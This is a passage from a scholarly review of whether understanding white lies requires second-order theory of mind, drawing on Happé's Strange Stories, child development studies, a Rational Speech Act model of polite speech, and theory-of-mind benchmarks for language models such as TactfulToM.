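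Roby and Scott (2016), in *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, suggest another explanation, this time for why schoolchildren find tests like the Strange Stories difficult. In a later Strange Story, a nervous woman is walking home at night when a man comes up to ask her the time, and she begs him to take her purse and not hurt her. To explain this, a reader has to infer that she mistook him for a robber. This requires representing only a first-order false belief, which schoolchildren can certainly do. Roby and Scott think they may instead lack knowledge of the situation, which children acquire by spending time with other people and talking about what others think.

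Both explanations treat a story's difficulty as separate from the order of belief it involves. Neither readily explains why scores on Happé's stories followed performance on the belief tasks so closely, unless poor use of context or a lack of social knowledge also lowers scores on the belief tasks. That is possible, but Happé's data can't show it.

Her results do count against one of the simpler explanations. The 18 autistic participants who passed first-order tasks had no special trouble with figures of speech such as having a frog in one's throat. Five of them (28 per cent) gave a wrong mental-state explanation, compared with 31 per cent of the non-autistic children. Happé suggests that people can learn such frozen expressions without any understanding of mental states. If these participants had treated "It's lovely, thank you" as another frozen expression, white lies should have been about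 as easy for them. Instead, nine of the 18 made errors, compared with four of the 26 non-autistic children. Knowing the rules for receiving presents may help a child behave well, but the child may not think of those rules when asked why Helen spoke as she did.

### Whether a polite child understands the lie

Defenders of the second-order requirement can reply that someone who only follows a convention does not understand Helen's remark as a lie. A child who has learned to say "It's lovely, thank you" will say it whether the present is the rabbit they wanted or a set of encyclopedias, and can explain both remarks in the same way. Happé's comprehension question partly addresses this objection, because a reader who says that Helen's remark wasn't true has noticed a difference between the two cases. But a remark can be false and polite without being a lie, as when a servant says "Madam is not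 at home" and the visitor understands that she isn't receiving guests.

So the reply succeeds against the explanation from convention alone. It also succeeds against at least the simplest version of the explanation from feelings, because a reader who thinks only that nice words cheer people up has missed the deception. To recognize a lie, as traditionally defined, the reader has to see that Helen thinks her remark is false and intends her parents to believe it.

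A reader can recognize Helen's white lie by combining a first-order belief with a kind motive, provided that the two are connected. The reader has to understand that Helen intends her parents to think she is pleased, which is a belief inside an intention. Noticing that the parents will be fooled and that Helen is kind isn't enough, because both would still be true if they had misheard a grumble as thanks, and then she would not have lied. Her intention makes the false remark a lie, and her wish to spare her parents makes it a white lie. The reader doesn't need to consider what Helen believes about her parents' knowledge.

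A reader who already sees that Helen wants her parents to believe her knows that she isn't joking. So the defenders seem wrong about Helen's case if they reply that a reader can't rule out a joke without considering what she thinks her parents know. That argument has more force when a story leaves open whether the speaker wants to be believed, as with Frank and his dirty dishes, where the main clue is what Frank thinks his grandfather knows. For a story as plain as Helen's, the defenders have shown that the reader must grasp a nested intention, but not that the reader must also grasp a second-order belief.

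### Joking before theory of mind

Psychologists have mostly defended the second-order requirement for irony, and *Playing with Expectations* (Airenti, 2016) challenges it. The standard view is that children understand irony only from about five or six, because they have to attribute second-order beliefs to the speaker. Airenti collected parents' reports of what their children said at home. On a rainy day, a four-year-old proposed going to the beach because the weather was so fine. When a mother dropped two glasses while washing up, her three-year-old told her she was really good at doing the dishes. We would call these remarks ironic if an adult made them.

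Airenti argues that these children learn communication as a set of games, each with its own conditions, and discover that breaking the conditions on purpose is funny. She does not credit them with an early theory of mind. Babies already do something similar when they hold out an object and snatch it back. A two-year-old who is asked what noise a horse makes says "moo" and laughs. Irony grows out of the same teasing, and its difficulty depends on how much shared knowledge it requires. In the case of the broken glasses, the child and her mother need to share only what they can both see on the floor. A child can therefore use an ironic remark appropriately long before she can explain what makes it ironic.

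Parents' reports are weak evidence of what a child intended, and Airenti accepts that they don't allow precise measurement. But she also cites an experiment in which she and Angeleri gave children aged three to six and a half a test of understanding jokes and irony, along with first- and second-order theory-of-mind tasks that included the ice-cream story. Understanding humour correlated with theory of mind, but they attributed the correlation to language ability and age, which affected both. These factors could also explain the similar association in the studies of lies and jokes described earlier, on which the argument for necessity partly rests.

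Extending this to white lies is harder, because Airenti separates non-literal communication from "proper deceit" and holds that planning a deceit does require theory of mind. In one of her examples, a three-year-old with her thumb in her mouth laughs and tells her mother "I am not sucking my thumb". Airenti takes this as teasing, since a child who meant to lie would have tried to hide the thumb. Helen, by contrast, does hide her disappointment. Her remark counts as non-literal communication only if it is just a move in the game of receiving presents, which nobody is expected to believe. If Helen wants her parents to believe her, then on Airenti's account she needs theory of mind too. But the ability Airenti describes is that of instilling false beliefs in others, which requires only a first-order attribution.

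### The white-lie hypothesis

In *False-belief understanding and why it matters*, Baillargeon, He and colleagues (2013) connect white lies directly to false beliefs. Their "white-lie hypothesis" is that understanding false beliefs lets people keep what they think and feel separate from what they convey to others, which helps them cooperate and live together in large groups. For example, someone who knows that their grandmother can be wrong about how much they liked a sweater can leave her happily mistaken.

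This needs only first-order belief attribution, as in the task with Jill and the toy. The hypothesis therefore doesn't support the claim that understanding a white lie requires second-order theory of mind, although its name might suggest that it does. It doesn't refute that claim either, because it is about telling white lies, not recognising them.

The link between white lies and false-belief understanding is also uncertain. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* notes that the only two earlier studies found no significant relation between preschoolers' false-belief understanding and their lies to help others. But lies to help others include more than lies to spare feelings, and two null results are only weak evidence.

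### How a model of polite speech produces a white lie

A mathematical model can show exactly what a speaker has to consider before a white lie becomes the best thing to say. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a speaker, Ann, who has to tell Bob how good his poem was. She privately rates it from zero to three hearts, and can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing.

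The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words by predicting their effect on a listener, and listeners interpret words by asking why a speaker would have chosen them. The simplest listener takes words literally, and a "first-order" speaker addresses that listener. A more suspicious listener reasons about the first-order speaker and wonders whether Ann was just being nice. A "second-order" speaker plans for this suspicious listener. These labels count rounds of reasoning between speaker and listener, and do not match the psychologists' orders of belief.

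Ann weighs up to three utilities, where a utility is a number for how well some words serve a goal:

- **Informing.** This is ln P(s | w), the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the true state s after hearing the words w. It is zero if he is certain of the truth and becomes more negative the more he is misled.
- **Kindness.** This is the average value to Bob of what the words lead him to believe, measured in hearts.
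- **Appearance.** This is ln P(φ | w), where φ is the mix of goals that Ann wants Bob to see in her. A φ of 1 means that she cares only about informing him, and a φ of 0 that she cares only about being kind.

The second-order speaker's total is

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C(w),

where each ω is the weight on a goal (informing, kindness and appearance, in that order) and C(w) is a small cost for longer phrases. She doesn't always choose the best option, but the higher its total, the more likely she is to choose it. The first-order speaker has only the first two goals, weighted φ and 1 − φ.

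An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a white lie. Suppose the poem can only be awful, worth zero hearts, or superb, worth three, and Ann can only say "terrible" or "amazing". A literal Bob assigns a probability of 0.9 to whichever word he hears being right. Ann thinks the poem is awful. Both replies are equally short, so length doesn't affect her choice.

| For an awful poem | "Terrible" | "Amazing" |
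|---|---|---|
| Probability Bob gives to the truth | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Informing utility | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Kindness utility | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Total for a frank Ann (φ = 0.8) | −0.02 | −1.30 |
| Total for a kind Ann (φ = 0.2) | 0.22 | 1.70 |

Frank Ann does better with the truth and kind Ann does better with the white lie, with the switch at a φ of about 0.52. So far, Ann has only had to predict what Bob will believe about his poem and how much he would like believing it. She hasn't considered what he will think of her. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an earlier version of the model with only these two goals, frankness and kindness, and that version also makes white lies more likely.

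Before Ann speaks, a suspicious Bob thinks she is equally likely to be frank or kind, and the poem equally likely to be awful or superb. If choices follow the totals in the simplest way the model allows, kind Ann calls an awful poem "amazing" 81 per cent of the time and frank Ann 22 per cent. When Bob hears "amazing", he therefore thinks there is only a 64 per cent chance that the poem is superb, and a 61 per cent chance that Ann is kind. If she had said "terrible", he would have been 76 per cent sure that she is frank.

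A second-order Ann can take these conclusions into account. In this example, her weights are 0.3 on informing, 0.3 on kindness and 0.4 on appearance, and the first two utilities are recalculated for the suspicious Bob. Changing only her desired image then changes her choice. If she wants to look kind, "amazing" scores 0.07 and "terrible" −0.49, so she tells the white lie. If she wants to look frank, "amazing" scores −0.10 and "terrible" −0.02, so she tells the truth.

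Only the appearance term requires Bob's inference about Ann. The second-order speaker's other two utilities also depend on a listener who is suspicious of her, but the first-order speaker shows that they make sense without one. So in this model, a white lie can come from kindness and a first-order prediction alone.

People seem to do more than this when they choose polite words. Yoon and colleagues asked 202 Americans what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. A model with only the goals of informing and being kind accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in their choices. Adding a concern for appearance raised this to 97 per cent, and a statistical comparison that penalises extra flexibility strongly favoured the full model. Appearance also received the largest weight in all three conditions, although nobody had mentioned it to the participants. It helped explain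 why people chose phrases like "It wasn't terrible" when Ann wanted to be both honest and kind about a very bad poem, but outright white lies can be explained without it.

All of this concerns the speaker, but a person reading Helen's story has to infer the motive from the remark. In the small example, a reader who knows that the poem is awful and hears Ann call it "amazing" should be 79 per cent sure that she is the kind Ann. If the reader reaches this figure by following Ann's calculation, they are attributing to her a prediction about what Bob will believe. This is a second-order belief attribution, so the model gives the defenders some support.

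But the 79 per cent figure depends only on how often kind and frank people praise awful poems, which is 81 and 22 per cent of the time respectively. A reader who had learned those rates from experience could reach the same figure without thinking about Bob. Similarly, when the equations are fitted to language models' answers, as in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), a good fit does not show whether a model chose its words by going through the reasoning in the equations.

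## What studies of children show

The developmental reading of the claim is that children must be able to attribute second-order beliefs before they can understand white lies. If so, no child who fails a sound second-order test should understand white lies. Psychologists have often studied how children's lies relate to their theory of mind, but they have rarely looked for children who fail such a test and still understand white lies. Most report correlations, which cannot settle whether one ability is necessary for another.

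### What would count as evidence

Suppose 100 children take a white-lie test and a second-order test, with these invented results:

| | Passes second-order test | Fails second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Understands white lies | 40 | 10 |
| Doesn't understand white lies | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between the two tests is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6, which most psychologists would call strong. But ten children understood white lies and failed the second-order test. If the test is sound, each of them is a counterexample to the claim that understanding white lies requires second-order theory of mind. The ten who passed only the second-order test don't contradict this claim, because an ability can be necessary without being sufficient.

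A correlation can also be weak when the data fit the necessity claim perfectly. If 20 children passed both tests, 60 passed only the second-order test and 20 failed both, no child would have passed the white-lie test alone, yet the correlation would be only 0.25. Testing the claim therefore requires the number of children who passed only the white-lie test (the top right cell), which a correlation doesn't show.

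Even that count can be wrong, because tests misclassify some children. Suppose all 50 children who understand white lies can attribute second-order beliefs, but one in five of them loses track of the second-order story and answers wrongly. The count would then include ten false counterexamples. A test can also miss a real counterexample, because a child who understands white lies but can't attribute second-order beliefs may guess the right location in a two-location story and be counted in the top left cell.

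### Recognising and judging white lies

*Theory of Mind and Preschoolers' Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies* (Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews, 2019) is the most direct study of children's understanding of white lies. The researchers told 99 Canadian four- and five-year-olds eight short stories illustrated with photographs of toy figures. In the politeness stories, a child disliked something, such as a book from her father, and either admitted it or pretended to like it. In the misdeed stories, a child had done something wrong, such as not brushing her teeth, and either confessed or denied it.

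After each story, the experimenter checked that the child remembered what had happened and what the speaker had said. The experimenter then asked whether the statement was a lie, whether it was the truth, whether it was good or bad to say it, and whether the speaker should get in trouble. Children were credited with recognising a lie only if they said both that it was a lie and that it wasn't the truth, so a child answering at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time. On average, the children recognised 61 per cent of the polite lies and about 72 per cent of the lies about misdeeds.

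After allowing for age and vocabulary, first-order false-belief scores accounted for about 15 per cent of the remaining variation in how well children recognised lies, and 19 per cent in how well they recognised true statements. Second-order scores predicted how harshly children judged liars and how much they would punish them, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in each. Vendetti and colleagues conclude that recognising a lie requires first-order understanding and that judging it morally relies on second-order understanding. For the reasons above, "requires" is too strong a conclusion to draw from a regression.

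The children's average scores allow a rough test of whether second-order theory of mind is necessary for recognising polite lies. Only 32 per cent of the children passed the second-order test, a single story about a hidden book. If all of them recognised both polite lies, they would contribute 0.64 to the average score of 1.22 out of 2. The remaining 0.58 would have to come from the 68 per cent who failed, so those children must have recognised at least 43 per cent of the polite lies. That is well above 25 per cent, so some children who could not pass the second-order test seem to have recognised polite lies.

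This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The 25 per cent figure holds only if children guessed separately on the two questions. A child who knew that a lie is the opposite of the truth, but didn't know which she had heard, would get both questions right half the time. There was also only one second-order story, so some of the children who failed it may have been capable of second-order reasoning.

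A more serious limitation is that the children only had to notice a mismatch between what the speaker felt and what she said, both of which they already knew. Nobody asked them why she said it, so a child could pass without understanding that the lie was kind. The task is much closer to Happé's comprehension question than to her justification question.

The moral judgments bear more directly on whether children see a white lie as kind. Overall, children rated polite lies as only slightly bad, at −0.25 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −1.78 for lies about misdeeds. Five-year-olds rated lies as worse than true statements, but four-year-olds made no clear distinction. Children with higher second-order scores judged liars more harshly, although we might expect the opposite if second-order reasoning helped them see the good in a white lie. But Vendetti and colleagues combined the two kinds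 of lie in this analysis, so these children could still have judged polite liars less harshly than other children did.

Asking older children whether a white lie is a lie can be a misleading test of what they understand. Vendetti and colleagues cite several studies in which older children and adults were less willing to call a polite falsehood a lie than to call a denial of wrongdoing one. A ten-year-old who says that praising an ugly scarf "isn't really lying" may understand the situation very well. In 2015, Cheung, Siu and Chen found the same reluctance in children aged seven to eleven, and only marginal relations between the children's judgments of lies and their theory of mind.

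*Effect of empathic ability on white lie cognition among autism spectrum disorder* distinguishes inferring the liar's mental state from judging how far the lie is meant to benefit someone else and from judging whether it is morally acceptable. Vendetti and colleagues measured moral evaluation and a simple form of recognition. The claim that understanding a white lie requires second-order theory of mind is mainly about inferring the liar's mental state, which their questions barely tested.

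*Influence of false beliefs and empathy on white lies among children* (2024) compares children with mild intellectual disabilities and typically developing children. In both groups, false-belief and empathy scores predicted white-lie scores, and false-belief scores were the stronger predictor. The standardised coefficients for false beliefs and empathy were 0.56 and 0.30 in the group with intellectual disabilities, and 0.55 and 0.27 in the other group. However, the study used a single false-belief score, so it can't establish which order of belief matters. The published figures for the children with disabilities also contain a mistake. They give the share of variance explained as 0.27 before adjusting for the number of predictors and 0.34 afterwards, but this adjustment can never raise the share.

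### Telling white lies

Telling a white lie takes one fewer level of attribution than understanding someone else's, so a child who tells white lies but fails second-order tests does not disprove the claim that understanding a white lie requires second-order theory of mind. A child who understands white lies may also prefer to be honest. But studies of children telling white lies can show whether second-order ability helps them lie kindly.

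Some children tell white lies as early as age three. In a 2002 study by Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, children aged three to seven were about to photograph an experimenter who had a red mark on their nose when the experimenter asked, "Do I look okay for the picture?" Most children of every age told a white lie. Talwar and her colleagues later suggested that the youngest may simply have wanted to please the adult or avoid a bad reaction. If so, their lies were not white lies in the full sense, even though they used the same words.

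Children seem much less willing to tell a kind lie when it is for the benefit of a character in a story. In *Situation-sensitive use of insincerity*, Airenti and Angeleri (2011) told 80 Italian children 16 picture stories and asked what one character would reply to another. In some stories the truth would get the character into trouble, and in others it would be impolite. When a child answered truthfully, the experimenter asked a more leading question about the effect of the reply and let the child change the answer.

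| Age | Lied to avoid trouble | After the prompt | Told a white lie | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 18% | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 36% | 45% | 25% | 36% |
| 6 | 55% | 74% | 43% | 65% |

The children had no general difficulty saying things that weren't true. In stories about pretend play and fantasy, every age group went along with the fiction at least 88 per cent of the time. From the age of four, children knew that some replies could disappoint the other person, but many still told the truth. Airenti and Angeleri think some of the older children told the truth for moral reasons and took the experimenter's prompt as permission to lie.

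White lies became common around the age when many children begin to pass the easier second-order tests. But Airenti and Angeleri gave no false-belief tests, so they can't show that the children who began telling white lies had also begun to pass second-order tests. Children of this age are also learning a lot about manners, and that alone might explain the rise in white lies.

Researchers can separate manners from concern for feelings by varying how much the other person needs cheering up. In *Children tell white lies to make others feel better*, Warneken and Orlins (2015) had a person show children her artwork after she had either said she was sad about it or seemed indifferent. Children aged seven and over were more likely to lie to the sad artist, while five-year-olds showed only a trend in that direction. After an adult had demonstrated white lies, five-year-olds also told more of them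 to the sad artist. A child who was only following a rule about praising people's work would have no reason to treat the two artists differently. But neither following such a rule nor responding to the artist's sadness requires a belief about a belief.

In a doctoral dissertation, Klafka found that three-year-olds told lies to benefit someone else but still struggled to talk about them explicitly.

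Broomfield, Robinson and Robinson tested second-order ability directly in 2002. They asked children aged four to ten what a story character should say after receiving a disappointing present. According to Airenti and Angeleri, the children who suggested a false answer passed a second-order false-belief test, but so did many who suggested the truth. Broomfield and her colleagues suggested that second-order ability is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a white lie, and the result seems to fit that. But, as with Happé's comparison groups, the result means little unless a good number of children failed the second-order test.

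Williams (2015), in *The Development of Lie-telling*, put 79 Canadian children aged six to twelve in a position much like Helen's with her encyclopedias. Each child ranked five prizes, from a colourful toy spring to a knitted sock. Later a research assistant gave the child a prize they had ranked as undesirable, said she had picked it out herself, and asked, "How do you like the prize?" She also asked what they liked about it and what they planned to do with it. A different assistant then asked whether they would like to exchange it, and every child said yes.

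Forty-seven of the 79 children lied about liking the prize. The children's scores on two second-order false-belief stories did not reliably predict whether they lied. Each extra point was associated with about 1.2 times the odds of lying, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 2.1, so a moderate effect remains possible. Working memory and the ability to suppress an automatic response did predict lying.

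When the questions continued, 25 of the 47 liars gave plausible answers, such as "I like how soft they are". The other 22 gave themselves away with answers like "I don't know" or a plan to give the prize to a brother. The children who kept up the lie had higher second-order scores. One possible explanation is that children can say a stock phrase like "I like it" without considering what the giver will infer. They have no stock phrase to explain why they would want an unattractive sock, so they have to work out what would convince the giver.

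These are all correlations, and older or more verbal children may do better at everything. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, tried to establish cause and effect through training. They recruited 115 Chinese third- and fourth-graders and gave them disappointing presents, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper. Thirty-five told a white lie and left the study at that point. Another 14 didn't complete it, leaving 66 children aged nine and ten, none of whom had lied. An inability to follow a second-order story probably doesn't explain why so many children of this age were honest.

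Half of the 66 children had four weekly lessons based on the Strange Stories, in which they discussed what the characters thought and felt. The control group discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, all the children took a four-story version of the test and received another disappointing present.

| | Strange Stories score, out of 8 | White-lie score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained group, before | 3.88 | 0 |
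| Trained group, two weeks after | 6.47 | 0.81 |
| Trained group, six months after | 3.81 | 0.38 |
| Control group, before | 3.88 | 0 |
| Control group, two weeks after | 3.52 | 0.21 |
| Control group, six months after | 4.12 | 0.44 |

Children's white-lie scores included one point for lying and another for keeping up the lie. The training clearly changed what the children did, but the difference between the groups had disappeared after six months. Gao and colleagues take the results as evidence that advanced theory of mind plays a causal role, at least in the short term.

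The lessons may have taught the children something more specific than theory of mind. Gao and colleagues left out the white-lie story to avoid giving the answer away, but they kept stories about persuasion. In one, a girl who wants a turn on a swing falsely tells her friend that his mother needs him at home. The children also discussed what a character could say to change another character's mind. They may have learned that adults would discuss useful lies without condemning them, and then told one themselves. The control group had no such stories and did not do the writing and vocabulary exercises either.

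Even if better mind-reading did cause the lies, that would not show that second-order attribution is necessary for them. The lessons covered emotions, intentions and first-order beliefs as well as second-order ones, and more practice with any of these might have helped. And if second-order attribution did help, other things could still have led to the same lies.

The wider literature gives no reason to expect a strong link between theory of mind and lying. Gao and colleagues report that a 2021 meta-analysis by Lee and Imuta found only small associations between the two, and these were similar for prosocial and antisocial lies. Most of the studies it combined were correlational. A 2019 longitudinal study by Talwar and others found no association between children's theory of mind and the lies they told at four and six, including prosocial lies, either at each age or over time.

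### Keeping up a lie, bluffing and catching liars

Second-order ability has a clearer role in deceptions that depend on what another person thinks the child knows. In a standard experiment, an adult leaves a child alone with a hidden toy and tells her not to peek. Most children peek, and many deny it afterwards. The adult then asks them to guess what the toy is. To keep up the lie, a child who peeked has to pretend not to know. Psychologists call it semantic leakage when she gives herself away by naming the toy correctly.

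In 2007, Talwar, Gordon and Lee linked schoolchildren's second-order understanding to keeping up a lie. In 2008, Talwar and Lee found that the initial denial correlated with first-order false-belief understanding, while feigning ignorance afterwards was related to second-order understanding. This fits, since feigning ignorance involves an extra level of attribution.

These results help explain why the children in Williams's study needed more second-order ability to keep up a white lie than to tell one. They do not show that someone needs this ability to understand a white lie like Helen's, because her parents ask no follow-up questions after she says, "It's lovely, thank you."

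A double bluff makes similar demands. In *Children's second-order lying*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2018) asked children to hide a coin in one hand and tell an opponent where it was. The opponent sometimes distrusted them and looked in the other hand, so a child who always lied would often lose the coin. To win, children had to switch between lying and telling the truth, which they could do from the age of four.

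Children's ability to tell a lie from a joke was related to second-order ignorance attribution, but not to second-order false-belief understanding. Telling a white lie from a joke also requires only second-order ignorance attribution, which is the easier of the two. Researchers who use only false-belief tests may therefore find children who understand white lies but fail the tests. These children would be counterexamples to the claim that white lies require second-order false-belief understanding, which is a stronger claim than the argument for a second-order requirement supports.

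A child who switched at random would sometimes win such games, so a successful deception doesn't always reflect second-order thought. Simpler hide-and-seek games, in which the opponent always believes the child, may require even less. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (2021), three- and four-year-olds who understood that people can want different things were more likely to lie later. Understanding what others know was only a marginal predictor. Wang, Gao and Shao (*Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, 2024) tested 104 Chinese preschoolers three times at four-month intervals and found that earlier false-belief understanding predicted later lying, but not the reverse. They used first-order tests throughout and added a second-order test only at the end. Children in both studies lied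 to win stickers, so we can't learn much from either about lies told out of kindness.

Catching a liar is closer to what a reader of a white-lie story does. In *It takes one to know one*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2025) gave 128 Dutch-speaking children aged four to fourteen a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put something there, without mentioning an apple. Peter says, "I did not put anything in your bed." Tom says, "I did not put an apple in your bed." When the experimenter asked who did it and why they thought so, 73 per cent of the children identified Tom and explained that he knew about the apple.

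The children also answered first- and second-order questions about a chocolate bar and justified their answers. From the percentages and group sizes that Yeter and colleagues report, one can reconstruct the table that a test of necessity needs:

| | Justified second-order answer | Didn't justify second-order answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the lie | 75 | 19 |
| Didn't explain the lie | 19 | 15 |

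The correlation is about 0.24. Of the 34 children who failed to give and justify the right second-order answer, 19 still explained how Tom had given himself away. When Yeter and colleagues included both orders of belief in one analysis, only first-order justifications predicted whether children could explain the lie. Children who could give them had about four times the odds of explaining it, or three times after adjusting for age.

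If the results for these 19 children are taken at face value, second-order attribution isn't necessary for catching this kind of liar. But the measure is noisy. Of the 21 children who failed to justify a first-order answer, nine still explained Tom's lie. The children in the study were nine years old on average, so most of those failures probably reflect trouble explaining an answer or a lapse of attention, rather than an inability to attribute a belief. The same is likely true of some of the 19.

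Tom's lie also poses a different problem from Helen's. A child can solve it by noticing that Tom knows something he shouldn't, which is a first-order attribution of knowledge. Tom lies to protect himself, but the child doesn't have to work that out. The result counts against the idea that all lies require second-order reasoning from an onlooker, but a white lie could still be harder.

### Which version of the claim survives

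Children who do well on second-order tests tend to be better at keeping up a lie, and they judge liars more severely. This supports the modest developmental claim that second-order ability helps with some of the more demanding parts of lying and of thinking about lies. It doesn't support the stronger claim that children must pass a second-order false-belief test before they can understand a white lie. Vendetti and colleagues' averages and the table from the Dutch study are evidence against that claim, though they concern recognising a polite lie and catching a selfish one. None of these studies reports how many children correctly explained a white lie but failed a second-order test. The conceptual reading also remains open, because children's scores can't determine what should count as understanding.

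A decisive study would give the same children, probably aged four to eight, white-lie stories and several short second-order tests. Some tests should cover ignorance and others false belief, so that researchers can tell which ability children lack. Researchers should also ask first-order questions about equally long stories, to identify children who fail because of memory or language.

Giving each child several tests would make the apparent counterexamples much more convincing. Suppose again that one test wrongly fails a fifth of the children who have the ability. Among 50 such children, it would produce ten false counterexamples. If researchers gave three tests and counted only children who failed all of them, the expected number would fall to 50 × 0.2³, or 0.4, provided the errors were independent. But a child with weak language might fail all three for the same reason, so the first-order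 questions would still matter.

The white-lie stories would need to distinguish a child who follows what Helen thinks from one who knows only that people should be polite. Besides the original story and the variant in which Helen knows that her parents overheard her complaining, the researchers should include a version in which her parents overheard her but she doesn't know it. Her remark is still a white lie there, because she expects her parents to believe it.

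A child who relies on manners would explain all three remarks the same way. A child who considers only what the parents know would group the two overheard complaints together, and one who considers what Helen thinks they know would group the two white lies together. The experimenter should ask for an explanation as well as a choice between a lie and a joke, because the choice alone would allow the same shortcut as the story of Frank's dirty dishes.

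The researchers would then count the children who explained the white lies well but failed every second-order test, and retest them a few weeks later. If a substantial number still showed this pattern, second-order attribution would not be a developmental precondition for explaining white lies. If no children showed this pattern, even though many failed the second-order tests, that would support the claim that second-order attribution is a precondition much better than any correlation can.

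## White-lie tests given to language models

In 2020 Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed psychologists' theory-of-mind tests for young children and sorted the abilities involved into seven kinds, one of which is understanding non-literal communication such as irony and white lies. Researchers who build benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) have since worked from that list, which is one reason language models are tested on white lies. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes white lies among 36 abilities grouped according to the list.

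Liu and colleagues made the white-lie benchmark TactfulToM for a more specific reason. They call second-order theory of mind "a necessary condition for white lie understanding". If that were true, a white-lie test would also test second-order reasoning, and would be more lifelike than a story about an ice-cream van. A second, practical reason was that people increasingly use language models for tutoring, medical advice and care, where it helps to notice when someone is being kind instead of accurate.

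### Strange Stories given to models

The earliest of these tests reused Happé's stories or close imitations. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten. It used seven kinds of story in order of difficulty, from a plain lie to a double bluff, with the white lie fourth. The children did worse as the stories got harder, but most of the models declined less. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to a perfect score throughout, and several other large models matched or beat the children. Departing from the published wording made almost no difference to the larger models' scores.

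Other researchers found similar results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Meta's Llama3-70b answered every Strange Stories question correctly, according to the two language models that graded the answers. There were probably 14 stories, two of each kind, because the graders' agreement rates are all multiples of one-fourteenth. Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five kinds of theory-of-mind test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists GPT-4 as matching or outperforming adults on the Strange Stories.

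ToMBench, a Chinese and English benchmark from 2024 with eight kinds of task, has 20 white-lie items. Liu and colleagues object that 20 items are too few for a reliable score and that none involves a conversation. They also worry that models' training data may include established psychological tests. Happé published Helen's story and its scoring method in 1994, so both could be in that data.

### How TactfulToM builds a white lie

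Liu and colleagues wrote new material instead. Each of TactfulToM's 100 conversations starts from a lie, the truth, and the real reason for telling the lie. In Helen's case, the lie is that the encyclopedias are just what she wanted, the truth is that she wanted a rabbit, and the real reason is to spare her parents' feelings.

The one conversation they print in full is about four friends planning a cooking night. Donyae and Pearl both leave, and while they are away, Jamey tells Marithza about preferring casual places to upscale ones, which can be pretty expensive. Donyae comes back and leaves again. Then Pearl returns and asks whether everyone would like to try a new Italian restaurant downtown at the weekend. Jamey says that it sounds amazing, "but unfortunately, I have to work this weekend". According to the answer key, Jamey wants to decline politely without making Pearl feel bad about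 choosing an expensive restaurant.

All the coming and going controls who hears what. There are four roles, defined by how much of the white lie each character has access to:

| Role | What the character should know | In this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | The lie, the truth and the real reason | Jamey |
| Accomplice | The lie, the truth and the real reason | Marithza |
| Observer | The truth only | Donyae |
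| Target | The lie only | Pearl |

In some conversations the accomplice joins in the lie. None of the characters has discussed the matter before the conversation, so a reader can in principle work out what each of them knows from who was present.

The conversations also differ in how plainly they reveal the truth. At Level 1, someone states a truth that contradicts the lie. For example, Jamey might have told Donyae that the whole weekend was free. At Level 2, the stated truth is compatible with the lie. For example, Jamey might have mentioned being undecided about what to do. At Level 3, nobody states the truth, and a reader has to suspect the lie from the motive alone. The printed conversation appears to be Level 3, because Jamey says nothing else about the weekend.

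Liu and colleagues sort the lies into five classes by motive. Two classes contain Pareto lies, which also benefit the liar, and three contain altruistic lies.

| Class | Kind of lie | Example | Conversations | Comprehension questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social evasion | Pareto | Jamey has to work | 36 | 36 |
| Preserving imagination | Altruistic | Santa is real | 9 | 9 |
| Emotional soothing | Altruistic | A gentle story about a death | 14 | 7 |
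| Building confidence | Altruistic | Lily is very talented at music | 16 | 16 |
| Hiding a mistake | Pareto | – | 25 | 16 |

The last column is reconstructed, because Liu and colleagues publish only percentages. Within each class, these percentages are all multiples of the same fraction, such as one-sixteenth, so the results seem to come from 84 comprehension questions, not 100.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the conversations. Liu and colleagues never asked it to write a white lie, because early trials had shown that it was poor at detecting them. They gave it one element at a time in four steps, usually generated three or four versions of each later part, and kept the best. Three people checked every conversation for coherence, safety and whether the white lie was authentic. Seven of the 100 conversations were questioned by at least one checker, but never by a majority.

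### The questions

TactfulToM has about 6,700 questions, which Liu and colleagues produced by filling in templates. For Jamey's conversation they come out roughly as follows:

| Question type | What the question asks |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Was what Jamey told Pearl true? |
| Justification | Why did Jamey tell Pearl that? |
| Lie ability | Which statement about Jamey's and Pearl's beliefs explains the lie? |
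| Lie detectability | Which characters know the correct answer to the comprehension question? |
| Fact | Who discussed Jamey's real reason? |
| Belief | What does Jamey believe about Pearl's belief regarding the real reason? |
| Information access | Which characters know the real reason? |
| Answerability | Which characters know the correct answer to the fact question? |

The comprehension and justification questions are Happé's. Liu and colleagues label them first-order, even though they think answering both shows second-order ability. As with Helen's story, the correct justification is about feelings and needn't involve a belief about a belief.

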